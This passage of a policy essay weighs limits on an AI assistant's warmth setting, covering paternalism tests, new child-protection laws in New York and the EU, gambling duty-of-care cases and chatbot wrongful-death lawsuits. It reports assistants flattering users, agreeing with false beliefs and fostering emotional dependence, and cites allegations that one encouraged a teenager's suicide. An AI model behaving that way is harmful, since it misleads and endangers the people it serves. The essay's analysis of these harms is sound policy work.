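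Limiting the warmth setting for everyone avoids singling anyone out, but it takes the setting from more people than a limit only on users who seem vulnerable. The targeted limit, though, labels those users. A lonely man who has managed well all his life might reasonably mind being told he seems too fragile for a friendly tone more than he minds the neutral tone itself.

Restrictions can also take away real comfort. One reader who replied to Simo's essay wrote that a digital friend can be there at 3 a.m. when humans can't, and that having somewhere to take their worst feelings left them more patient with other people. A therapist made a similar point in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. Both are individual opinions, but trials have found that people feel better just after talking with a caring bot, and that relief has value even if they are no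 less lonely a month later.

Withdrawing a style from people who already depend on it is worse than never having offered it, because their distress is itself a harm, as the reaction to GPT-4o's first removal showed. If a company withdrew a style to reduce attachment, the most attached users would suffer most. A gradual change with notice would be kinder than a sudden one, and a company could stop offering a setting to new users before taking it away from existing ones.

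Some users may also move to a less careful service. The same reader compared them to the Little Mermaid, who goes to the Sea Witch when nobody else will help, and warned that plenty of "would-be sea witches" were waiting. This seems plausible, since gamblers shut out of licensed sites sometimes find unlicensed ones. But nobody has measured how many people would leave a mainstream assistant over its tone. The argument is also not enough on its own, because any company could use it to defend any harmful product by pointing to a worse competitor. It is strongest against a strict limit on something mild, because such a limit would push people away and protect them from very little.

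### Helping people who err without burdening the rest

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test that takes such costs into account. A rule is "asymmetrically paternalistic" if it greatly helps people who would make mistakes and costs little or nothing to people who wouldn't. They suggested that a rule is worth having when

pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

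Here p is the share of people who would make a mistake, B is the benefit of the rule to each of them, C is its cost to each of the others, I is the cost of running it, and ΔΠ is the change in companies' profits. All except p are measured in money or another common unit.

In an invented example that ignores running costs and profits, 10% of the people who choose More are making a mistake. A one-day wait before More takes effect benefits each of them by 5 points and harms each of the others by 0.1. Removing More altogether benefits each person making a mistake by 10 points and harms each of the others by 5.

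| Measure | Benefit per chooser | Cost per chooser | Net | Share in error at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day wait | 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | +0.41 | 2% |
| Removal | 0.1 × 10 = 1.00 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.50 | −3.50 | 33% |

Removing the More option helps each mistaken user twice as much as a waiting period does, but it is justified only if at least a third of the people choosing More are mistaken, while the waiting period is justified even if only one in fifty is.

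The test is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. A day without comfort could be a serious hardship for someone whose husband has just died, even if the average user is merely curious and would hardly mind waiting. No one knows p, because the popularity of More doesn't show how many people chose it by mistake. The test should also count any insult to users among the harms, which is easy to leave out because it doesn't appear in usage data.

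Critics distrust the people who would apply the test. Overcoming Bias found the article good on consumers' mistakes but weak on lawmakers'. The same doubt applies to companies, because the friction they favour on safety grounds may also suit their business. Cato Unbound warned that small restrictions make larger ones seem moderate. For example, a ban on smoking in aeroplanes once looked like the reasonable middle position and now looks permissive. That is a reason to attach evidence and a review date to each limit, but not a good reason to reject a one-day wait that can be judged on its own results.

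### Four people

A translator wants to set warmth to Less because she is tired of an assistant that praises every draft. Her choice harms nobody, and it may help her clients if a less warm assistant is more likely to point out a mistranslation. She knows what she dislikes and can change her mind at any time. Even on Conly's view, there is no case for delaying her, warning her or asking for her reasons.

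Suppose a man whose wife died last month wants to set his assistant's warmth to More. Grief may make him more likely to grow attached, but he can still tell that he finds the neutral tone unbearable. The choice is reversible and its likely harm is modest, so it doesn't need much deliberation to count as his own. If everyone had to wait a day to raise the warmth, the delay would come at the worst time for him. The company should give him the setting at once, tell him in a sentence how it may affect accuracy, and ask after a few weeks whether he still wants it. If he says he would like to rely on it less, the company can offer him a lock, but it shouldn't treat his bereavement as a reason to impose one.

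A woman in a manic episode may also want the More setting. Mania brings unusually high energy and confidence, usually with little sleep and often with poor judgement about risk. Mill made an exception for people in this kind of condition, those who were delirious or in a "state of excitement" that prevents reflection. If a warmer assistant also became more agreeable, it might endorse her plan to empty her savings account, so both parts of Mill's exception, impaired reflection and a risk of harm, could be present. Soft paternalism permits a temporary limit here. The case for limiting the assistant's agreement is stronger than the case for limiting its warmth, since it can stay kind without endorsing the plan.

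But a provider can't diagnose her from her messages. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a manic episode, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users it would flag about 11, of whom only one would be manic. The others might be novelists, night-shift workers or people in love. Anything the provider does to all 11 must therefore do almost no harm to the other ten. It could postpone an increase in warmth until the next day without announcing a suspicion, but freezing their accounts would be far too harmful.

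She could protect herself much better by asking the assistant, while she is well, to stay neutral and refuse requests for More whenever she writes through the night, and by naming a friend to contact. Psychiatrists call this a Ulysses contract. It is the strongest case for obeying the planner, because she knows from experience how an episode affects her judgement. Without such a contract, her possible gratitude later wouldn't be enough for Feinberg, and the justification for refusing her would have to come from her impairment at the time.

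A fifteen-year-old boy might want the warmest setting because he finds the assistant easier to talk to than his classmates. Mill's principle, which requires people to justify restricting an adult, doesn't cover him, and with a child the burden falls on those who object to the restriction. Yet Feinberg noted that children past a certain point had better not be treated as children, or they will never learn to act as responsible adults. A boy of fifteen can surely choose between a plain tone and a friendly one, and the choice is good practice. He is less able to judge an assistant that says it missed him, particularly if he has had few close friendships to compare it with. A provider could let him choose ordinary warmth freely and withhold relationship-seeking until he is older. Requiring a parent's permission for the friendly tone would be harder to defend, since some teenagers want a kind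 listener because of what is happening at home.

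## What limits can be put on the setting, and which are already in force?

From 1 January 2027, a company will probably be breaking New York law if its assistant tells a fifteen-year-old in the state that it missed him. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It is the strictest of several new measures on how AI systems relate to users, most of which protect children. The measures require some reminders for adults, who otherwise depend on the rules companies write for their own models. None of the laws described here mentions a warmth setting, so whether the More setting is lawful for a particular user depends on what the assistant says when it is on.

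### Limits by age

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps. The law exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other subjects. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally.

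The law bans twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Some, such as promoting self-harm, have little to do with tone. Warmth isn't on the list, but several related features are. The table shows how the law would probably treat six sentences in an assistant's reply to a pupil who says they are upset about failing a maths test.

| Sentence | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds upsetting. Shall we go through the questions?" | Allowed | It responds directly to a feeling the pupil mentioned |
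| "I felt sad when I read that." | Banned | It suggests that the assistant has human emotions |
| "You're obviously a genius at maths." | Banned | It is flattery |
| "I'll always be your friend." | Banned | It claims a personal relationship |
| "Last week you told me you were dreading this." | Banned | It uses a personal matter from an earlier session |
| "I'm proud of you for telling me that." | Unclear | It could be encouragement or flattery |

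The last sentence comes from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American nonprofit whose analysis is described in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). A company could apparently offer a fifteen-year-old a warm setting if the assistant kept to sentences like the first. But the law also bans anything framed as the assistant's personal opinion, even when the user has asked for one. An assistant that can't flatter a teenager's essay may therefore also avoid saying "I think your second paragraph is weak", though such candour is a good protection against flattery.

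The law also affects adults, because it bans these features for every user until the company has checked that the user is an adult. Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" isn't enough, although a company may accept a user's word that they are under 18. The company must offer more than one way to prove age, including at least one that doesn't require a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must normally delete the information as soon as the check is complete.

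Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant has 900 adult users and 100 users under 18 in New York. If 30% of the adults never complete the age check and 10% of the minors get past it, 270 adults will be restricted to the minors' version along with the 90 minors it protects, or three adults for every minor. Many of the 270 might not notice, since people who use an assistant for spreadsheets seldom need it to act like a friend. The burden falls mainly on adults who want a personal tone but don't want to prove their age, perhaps because of what they have confided.

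In January, many adults in New York may get a less personal assistant without having asked for one, while adults in New Jersey keep the old one, because the law doesn't apply to people who are physically outside New York. A provider could study the effects of the change by comparing the two groups' hours of use and loneliness over the following months. This wouldn't work if companies changed their assistants nationwide, which may be cheaper than maintaining two versions.

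New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the law's wording makes violations hard to avoid entirely. It covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" in a conversation. Suppose a model produces one banned sentence in every 10,000 replies, and a teenager receives 30 replies a day. Over a year of 10,950 replies, the chance of at least one banned sentence is

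1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,950 ≈ 0.67

So even if a model behaves well 99.99% of the time, about two in three such teenagers would see one. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is uncertain whether a single output could make a company liable. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that one of the Forum's analysts, Justine Gluck, told the Associated Press that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might respond by making its assistant cold to all teenagers, which the law doesn't require and which could hurt some of them.

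CCIA (2026), a technology industry lobby group, raised a different objection: the bill treated a 16-year-old doing research for school like a 7-year-old playing video games. It wanted the law to cover only children under 13. The complaint is reasonable, but that limit would leave out the teenagers most likely to confide in an assistant about a break-up or a quarrel at home. Different rules for different ages would address the complaint better.

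The ban on using earlier disclosures has a more serious flaw. It covers information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal life that is more than twelve hours old or from a previous session. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The assistant might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. The evidence for the ban is also thin. In the four-week trial of friendly and distant assistants, memory made little difference to most outcomes, though the participants were adults.

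### The European proposal

The EU is considering a similar law. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on some social media and video platforms by themselves. For chatbots, it proposes rules on design instead. The act is not yet in force because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to it.

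Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that the article covers general chatbots as well as companions and doesn't ban emotional engagement. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small companies, keep monitoring them afterwards. By default, they could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, but a safety exception should cover the peanut allergy. As in New York, the duties would apply unless the provider had established that the user was over 18, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026).

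The two laws would be hard to apply for different reasons. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each of those statements would probably breach New York's law, and an official could confirm this by reading the transcript. Under the European law, the provider would have to judge whether the statements together were likely to make a child dependent, perhaps weeks later. That test is closer to the harm, but nobody has set a threshold for it, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

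Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train models, even though training can make an assistant empathetic and agreeable without anyone adding a "friend" feature. A provider could remove every pet name from its system prompt and still have an assistant that children treat as a friend. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, but the draft article is less sweeping.

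Existing EU law does little to limit the setting. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found no EU framework specifically for AI companions. The AI Act bans manipulative practices, but BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, found in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that the ban is hard to apply to companions because it requires "significant harm", which often leaves out psychological harm.

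Some children confide in general assistants. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a French survey in June, in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they turned to it to confide. In the same age group, 40% reported using general-purpose tools at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. If parents don't know how often their children use an assistant, a rule that relies on parents to choose its warmth will miss many of the children it is meant for.

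The British government has also said it will restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots, including general-purpose ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality a Phrase Defining the Next Year of AI Regulation*. Whether the restriction covers a friendly tone will depend on how "intimate" is defined.

The long trials of friendly assistants recruited adults or university students, so lawmakers are acting without direct evidence of how these features affect children. Lawmakers can reasonably be more careful with children than the evidence on adults requires, but the bans may achieve less than they hope. Most of the 21 adults interviewed by Cao and colleagues didn't believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them as a person could. They told it very sensitive things anyway, because it seemed to understand their situation and was helpful.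 If teenagers are similar, they could still confide in an assistant that never claims to have feelings.

### Reminders and duties about dependence

Two American laws already in force rely largely on notices to users. New York's Artificial Intelligence Companion Models Law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. New York requires AI companions to remind every user, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, that they are not talking to a human. California requires the three-hour reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows to be minors. Both laws require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

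Neither law clearly covers or excludes general assistants. New York's older law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. An assistant with memory on fits both descriptions better when its warmth is set to More than when it is set to Less. Offering a warmer setting could therefore bring a company under a companion law, which gives it a reason to keep More fairly mild.

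In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft went further for adults than the final rules. It covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, which could include a general assistant. It required providers to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to watch for signs of dependence and step in when they found them. It also barred providers from designing products to replace social contact.

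Reminders inconvenience users very little, but they probably don't do much either. TikTok's hourly prompt cut teenagers' use by about a minute and a half a day. If Cao's interviewees are typical, most users already know that the assistant isn't human and don't need a notice. A notice may still help users who have begun to doubt this, and its effect on them matters more than its effect on the average user.

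A duty to detect dependence could do more, but it would have greater drawbacks. The provider would have to monitor people's emotions to decide who was too attached, and would sometimes be wrong. A novelist who spends nine hours a day with an assistant might get the same intervention as someone who has stopped seeing friends. A gentle question would do the novelist little harm, but a forced change of tone would be hard to justify.

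The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach general assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Arguably, if they simulate a lasting relationship |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Arguably, if they can meet social needs |
| New York's S9051B | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Yes |
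| British limits on "intimate functionalities" | Government plan | Yes |

### Floors that no setting can lower

A floor is a standard that the assistant has to meet at every setting. Truthfulness and a proper response to a crisis are the obvious candidates. The assistant should state the same dose for a medicine and give the same help to someone in danger, whatever tone the user has chosen.

Companies already write rules of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Users can change defaults such as tone, but neither they nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change the highest-ranked rules. The Model Spec also tells models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

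Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets users ask for blunt feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. But the constitution's honesty standard rules out even white lies, so a user could ask Claude to be gentle about a bad poem but not to say it is good. Claude should also always point people to emergency services when a life is in danger, whatever the business deploying it has said.

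Floors take almost nothing from users. Only people who want to be agreed with at the expense of the truth lose anything, and they may not know when this is happening. But a written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Researchers have found that warm models make more mistakes even when the instructions for warmth also ask for accuracy, and OpenAI has released a sycophantic model by accident.

A provider should therefore test a floor by measuring it. It could promise, for instance, that the error rate at More will never be more than one percentage point above the rate at Default. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of questions, n, needed at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ when the error rate is about p:

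n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Detecting a difference between a 10% error rate on Default and 11% on More would take about 15,000 questions per setting, or fewer if the same questions were used for both. The four question sets in the *Nature* study had 1,625 questions in total, so a university might struggle to run a test this sensitive, but a company could run it before every release. The test should include upset users, false beliefs and long conversations, because warm models have tended to make mistakes in those cases.

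The FIGS tests described earlier are direct evidence that instructions can support a floor on current assistants, though they reduced sycophancy without eliminating it.

### A cap on the range

Any warmth setting has a maximum, which the company currently chooses. None of the American or European measures described here sets a numerical limit. A regulator who wanted to set one would need a scale, such as the ten-point one used to score relationship-seeking in the four-week trial, and a rule for combining the scores of many replies into one figure.

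A cap on average warmth would be a poor rule. If 90 replies in 100 score 5.5 and the other ten are gushing and score 9.5, the average is 5.9, which meets a cap of 6. Those ten might all come on the evenings when the user is most upset. A limit on the share of replies above 8 would prevent this and, unlike New York's "at any point" rule, would allow a rare mistake.

The larger difficulty is deciding where to put the cap. Removing only the warmest settings could leave people at the level where attachment peaked in the trial. A cap low enough to avoid that peak would remove most of what the "More" option offers, even for people it helps or doesn't harm.

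It makes more sense to cap relationship-seeking and leave tone to the user. The assistant could then be as kind as the user liked, but it could never claim to have missed them or invent a childhood for itself. Nobody has tested this split for long enough to measure attachment, because the trial's setting changed both traits together. If kindness alone causes most of the attachment, the cap would achieve little.

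Any cap on warmth also has to work when a user types "talk to me as if you were my best friend", so the company would probably need to steer the model's activations as well as give it written instructions. A cap has no effect outside the company's own product.

### Slower to turn up than down

A warmth setting could borrow the gambling rule of quick tightening and slow loosening in one of three forms.

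A delay would make the More setting start a day after the user chose it. People would have to wait when they most want comfort, and the delay would spare them only the first evening of use, which is the least risky part.

If More had an expiry date, it would start at once and switch back to Default after, say, two weeks. This fits the evidence on attachment better, because separation distress grew over weeks while enjoyment faded. People who had forgotten about the setting would return to Default automatically, and anyone who missed More could turn it on again in seconds.

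With renewed consent, the assistant would ask after two weeks whether the user still wanted More, and would keep it on if they didn't answer. This differs from expiry only for people who ignore the question, and research on defaults suggests many would. If 600 of 1,000 users ignored it, expiry would move them to Default, while renewed consent would leave them on More.

Repeated questions could irritate users and teach them to tap "yes" without reading. Lengthening the intervals would help. If the setting lasted two weeks at first, then one month, then three, then six, a user who kept renewing it would answer four questions in the first year, compared with 26 if the company asked every two weeks. The company should also ask during the day, so that users don't always decide on nights when they can't sleep.

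The More setting in ChatGPT's menu does not expire, and neither New York's law nor the EU proposal would require it to. Nobody has trialled any of these three forms on an assistant. The case for them comes from gambling, where nobody has compared different delays either, so the intervals here are guesses that a provider would need to test.

### A lock the user sets in advance

A lock is the only one of these limits that the user chooses, and it burdens nobody else. But many people at risk won't use it, and those who do can switch to another app.

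New York's law may accidentally create a crude lock. If an adult claims to be under 18 and the company believes them, they would get the version without simulated emotion, flattery or personal memory, and would have to prove their age to switch back. Few adults would think of claiming to be under 18, and those who did might lose other features reserved for adults. But companies will have to build the under-18 version anyway. They could offer it openly to adults as a setting with a lock of a month or so, which would cost much less than designing one from nothing.

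### Publishing what happens

A rule could also require providers to publish the results of each setting without restricting which one users choose. California has taken a step in this direction. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to publish a child safety risk assessment every year and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Developers must also show how they tried to remove the risks, ABC News reports.

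Brinsa contrasts California's approach with New York's. California generally requires "reasonable measures", which gives a company a process it can point to, while New York looks at what the chatbot said. A company could follow California's process carefully and still have a harmful product. In New York, its chatbot could produce a banned sentence even if the company took every reasonable care.

A risk assessment could also describe emotional dependence as a moderate risk without reporting how many users are dependent. SB 1119 concerns children, whereas most people who choose More are presumably adults. A more useful report would give error and sycophancy rates for each setting, along with the user figures suggested earlier.

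Because of self-selection, a company that honestly published raw figures might be punished for serving lonely people. A regulator could therefore ask the largest providers for the delayed-start trial described earlier. Small providers don't have enough users for such a trial, so the regulator could ask them only for accuracy figures.

The options differ in who pays for them and in how much anyone knows about their effects on assistants.

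| Limit | Who bears most of the cost | What has been tested on assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits | Teenagers, and adults who won't prove their age | Nothing directly with children |
| Reminders | Almost nobody | Little; the best evidence is from social media |
| Floors | People who want agreement | Prompts that reduce sycophancy while keeping warmth |
| Cap | Everyone who wants more warmth | Attachment at five assigned levels, over four weeks |
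| Expiry or delay | People who are happy with More | Nothing; borrowed from gambling |
| Lock | The user who sets it | Nothing; borrowed from gambling and phones |
| Publication | The provider | Nothing |

### One control and one bad month

These limits can work together, and some make up for the others' weaknesses. A provider could combine them in one control for adults:

1. At every setting, error and sycophancy rates stay within one percentage point of Default, and crisis responses are the same.
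2. No setting allows the assistant to claim feelings or say it missed the user. The company enforces this inside the model where it can.
3. More starts immediately and expires after 14 days. The user can renew it, for a month the first time and longer after that.
4. Less also starts immediately, and the user can lock it for up to 30 days.
5. The provider publishes results for each setting every year.

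Elena, an invented bookkeeper, separates from her husband on 1 March. At one in the morning on 3 March, she sets warmth to More. The assistant becomes warmer at once and tells her that the setting will end on 17 March and that a kind tone doesn't make an answer more reliable. A one-day delay would have left her with the neutral voice that night. She ignores the on-screen mention of the lock.

On 9 March she writes that she is sleeping badly and plans to stop her antidepressants that evening, which she is sure is safe. Warm models have done worst on messages like this, which combine sadness with a false belief. The floor means she should get the same facts as at Default. The assistant tells her gently that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and that she should talk to her doctor first. The evidence that instructions can achieve this comes from simulated conversations, so the provider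 can't promise that the assistant will answer her correctly.

Later that night she asks the assistant to say that it misses her when she is at work. It declines and asks what her evenings are like now. She is a little hurt, and the provider should count that as a real drawback of the cap. Simulations suggest that steering could enforce the cap, though it might also make some answers worse.

The More setting expires on 17 March. The company waits until she opens the app at lunchtime to ask whether she wants to renew it, and shows her that she has talked to the assistant for 26 hours in the past two weeks, 11 of them after midnight, up from five hours in the two weeks before. She is surprised by the number but renews for a month. The control lets her do this, and she may well be right, because a voice that helps someone get through March can be worth 26 hours. Showing her the hours is another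 idea borrowed from gambling, and there is no evidence yet that it changes how people use an assistant.

On 29 March, after a weekend with her sister, she notices she has been composing messages to the assistant during dinner. She sets warmth to Less and locks it until 28 April. The lock and the expiry date are both borrowed ideas. At midnight on 2 April she wants the old tone back. The assistant won't change it, though it still answers her kindly and would help in an emergency. She can wait, ring her sister, or download a companion app without a lock, which would take about a minute.

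## Who answers for the harm when the user chose the setting?

Elena's lock held on 2 April. Suppose instead that she renewed it every month but a software fault kept the assistant warm, and that she talked to it every night until September and stopped seeing friends. She now has depression and has lost £9,000 in bookkeeping fees. If she lives in Leeds, the National Health Service (NHS) spends perhaps £1,500 on her therapy. Her sister has lost £1,000 in wages taking unpaid leave to look after her, and one of her clients has paid a penalty for a late tax return, but the provider has lost nothing and still has her as a subscriber.

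Who is to blame for this, who is legally liable and who ends up paying are separate questions. Elena and the provider could both deserve serious blame, because one party's fault doesn't reduce the other's. But a court dividing up £9,000 has to assign shares that add up to that amount. Unless a judgment or settlement moves the money, the losses stay with Elena, her sister, her client and the taxpayer.

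### What the person suing has to prove

Many claims of this kind rest on negligence. The person suing must show that the company owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect them from a certain kind of harm. They must also show that the company broke the duty and that this caused the harm.

When people harm themselves, it is often hard to establish that someone else owed them a duty. A driver owes a duty to everyone else on the road, but a bookshop has no duty to stop its customers from reading all night. Causation can be just as hard to establish, because the claimant normally has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the company's failure.

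Americans can also sue over a defective product, often without proving that its maker was careless. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Courts usually compare the product with a safer version that the company could have sold. For an assistant that claims to have missed its user, the safer version would be the same assistant without those claims.

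A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. But a warning doesn't necessarily excuse a bad design, such as a saw sold without a guard that would have cost two pounds.

The user's choice matters most in the company's defence. Under assumption of risk, people can't recover damages for harm from a danger they understood and freely accepted. The defence covers only that danger, so a boxer who accepts the risk of punches can still sue if the ring collapses. Under comparative fault, the court reduces the damages by the claimant's share of responsibility. If Elena were 40% responsible for her £9,000 loss, she would get £5,400. In some American states, including Indiana, she would get nothing if her share were more than half.

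### Gamblers who sued

Courts have decided several cases about what a gambling company owes a customer who chose to bet.

Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, won about £50,000 a year from gambling until 2005. On 5 June 2006 he asked William Hill, a British bookmaker, to bar him from telephone betting for six months. The employee he spoke to agreed and told him he needn't do anything more, but never set up the ban. Calvert kept betting and lost about £2 million, including £347,000 on the Ryder Cup, a golf tournament.

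The High Court judge held in 2008 that there is no general duty to stop people from harming themselves, according to the law firm CMS's account of the case, *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd*. William Hill's policy on problem gambling didn't create such a duty to problem gamblers in general. But the company took on a duty to Calvert when he asked to be banned and its employee agreed. The objection that stopping him would infringe his autonomy also failed, because he had asked for the ban.

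William Hill broke that duty, but Calvert still lost the case and had to bear his gambling losses himself. The judge found that Calvert would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, though more slowly. The Court of Appeal agreed that December. It held that William Hill had undertaken to stop him from placing telephone bets with it, not to stop him from gambling altogether, according to WLR Daily's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008).

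The High Court of Australia recorded in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013) that Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million at Crown, a Melbourne casino. In 14 months he bet a total of A$1.479 billion at baccarat, much of it money he had won and bet again. He had been diagnosed with pathological gambling, but he had no broken promise by Crown to rely on.

Kakavas's claim was for unconscionable conduct. Paterson and Ryan, in *Casino Not Liable for Bets Made by Problem Gambler*, trace this type of claim to equity, a body of law that judges developed to correct unfair results. Broadly, Kakavas had to show that he was at a special disadvantage in looking after his own interests and that Crown had knowingly exploited it. The High Court of Australia unanimously rejected the claim, holding that he could make rational decisions about his own interests and had sometimes chosen not to gamble at all.

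Addisons, an Australian law firm, thinks another gambler could still win by proving a continuous compulsion that the company knew about and actively tried to exploit. By analogy, a provider would be fairly safe if it only offered the More setting in a menu, but would take a real legal risk if it could see a user failing to cut down and then sent them messages recommending More.

The casino's conduct was worse in the American case. Caesars, which ran a riverboat casino in Indiana, knew that Genevieve Kephart of Tennessee was a pathological gambler. In March 2006 it offered her free transport, a hotel room, food and alcohol. She came and in one night lost $125,000 that the casino had advanced against her cheques. The cheques bounced, Caesars sued her, and she countersued for the damage to her health and family life.

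The Indiana Supreme Court rejected her claim in *Caesars Riverboat Casino, LLC v. Kephart* (2010). It found that Indiana's gambling laws had displaced any duty casinos might otherwise have not to entice known addicts, so it didn't decide whether such a duty would exist without those laws. The laws let gamblers exclude themselves for a year, five years or life by joining a register. The judges inferred from this that lawmakers wanted pathological gamblers to take responsibility for protecting themselves. Kephart could still contest the casino's claim for the unpaid cheques.

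One judge, Brent Dickson, dissented. He thought Kephart's failure to join the register might reduce her damages but should not end her case. That seems the better rule for a warmth lock. If a provider could avoid all responsibility by adding a lock to its menu, the lock might protect the company more than its users, most of whom would probably never turn it on. The majority's reasoning also depends on detailed laws covering the whole riverboat industry, and there are no comparable laws for assistants, even with the new rules for children.

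The most recent British case, *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), depended on what the company knew. Lee Gibson, a landlord, lost more than £1.4 million on the betting exchange Betfair between 2009 and 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. He had hidden the problem, shown the company evidence of a large property portfolio and repeatedly told it that he was comfortable with his spending.

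The law on whether operators owe gamblers a duty of care is less settled than the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) suggested when it told the industry that they owe no general duty. The trial judge found no relevant duty and also found that Gibson would have gambled elsewhere, but the Court of Appeal deliberately left both points undecided.

Unlike Gibson, users of assistants often write down how lonely they are. A company that stores this text doesn't necessarily know what it says, and few people would want its staff to read it. But OpenAI has already run software over millions of conversations to look for emotional cues, so it would find it harder than Betfair to argue that it had no means of knowing. The trial judge accepted that data alone could hardly have identified a problem gambler in those years, and the appeal judges noted that what data analysis can do today is a different issue.

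### The chatbot lawsuits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a death. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). She also declined, at that early stage, to accept that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

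Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. The boy had picked his character, one modelled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a user choosing an AI's manner. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide how that choice affected the company's responsibility.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In November, OpenAI responded that the death resulted from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required under-18s to have a parent's permission and barred users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI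 had programmed it to act.

A company's rules are a weak defence when it could easily foresee the misuse, particularly by a teenager in distress. The defence would be weaker still in a case about warmth, because a user who sets warmth to More in OpenAI's own menu is using ChatGPT as OpenAI offers it. OpenAI would have to argue that the user accepted the risk, which would require it to have explained the risk first.

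In February 2026, the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases so that one judge could manage them all (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who requested it had described ChatGPT's alleged defects as a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner that conveyed empathy, and sycophancy that affirmed users' emotions. These features are closely related to warmth, but the company built them in for everyone.

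MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers. A related claim is closer to the harm a warm setting might do. According to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert, an adult who has written a book on dependency, alleges that ChatGPT harmed him psychologically over several months in 2025. He also says OpenAI ignored four notifications about suicide.

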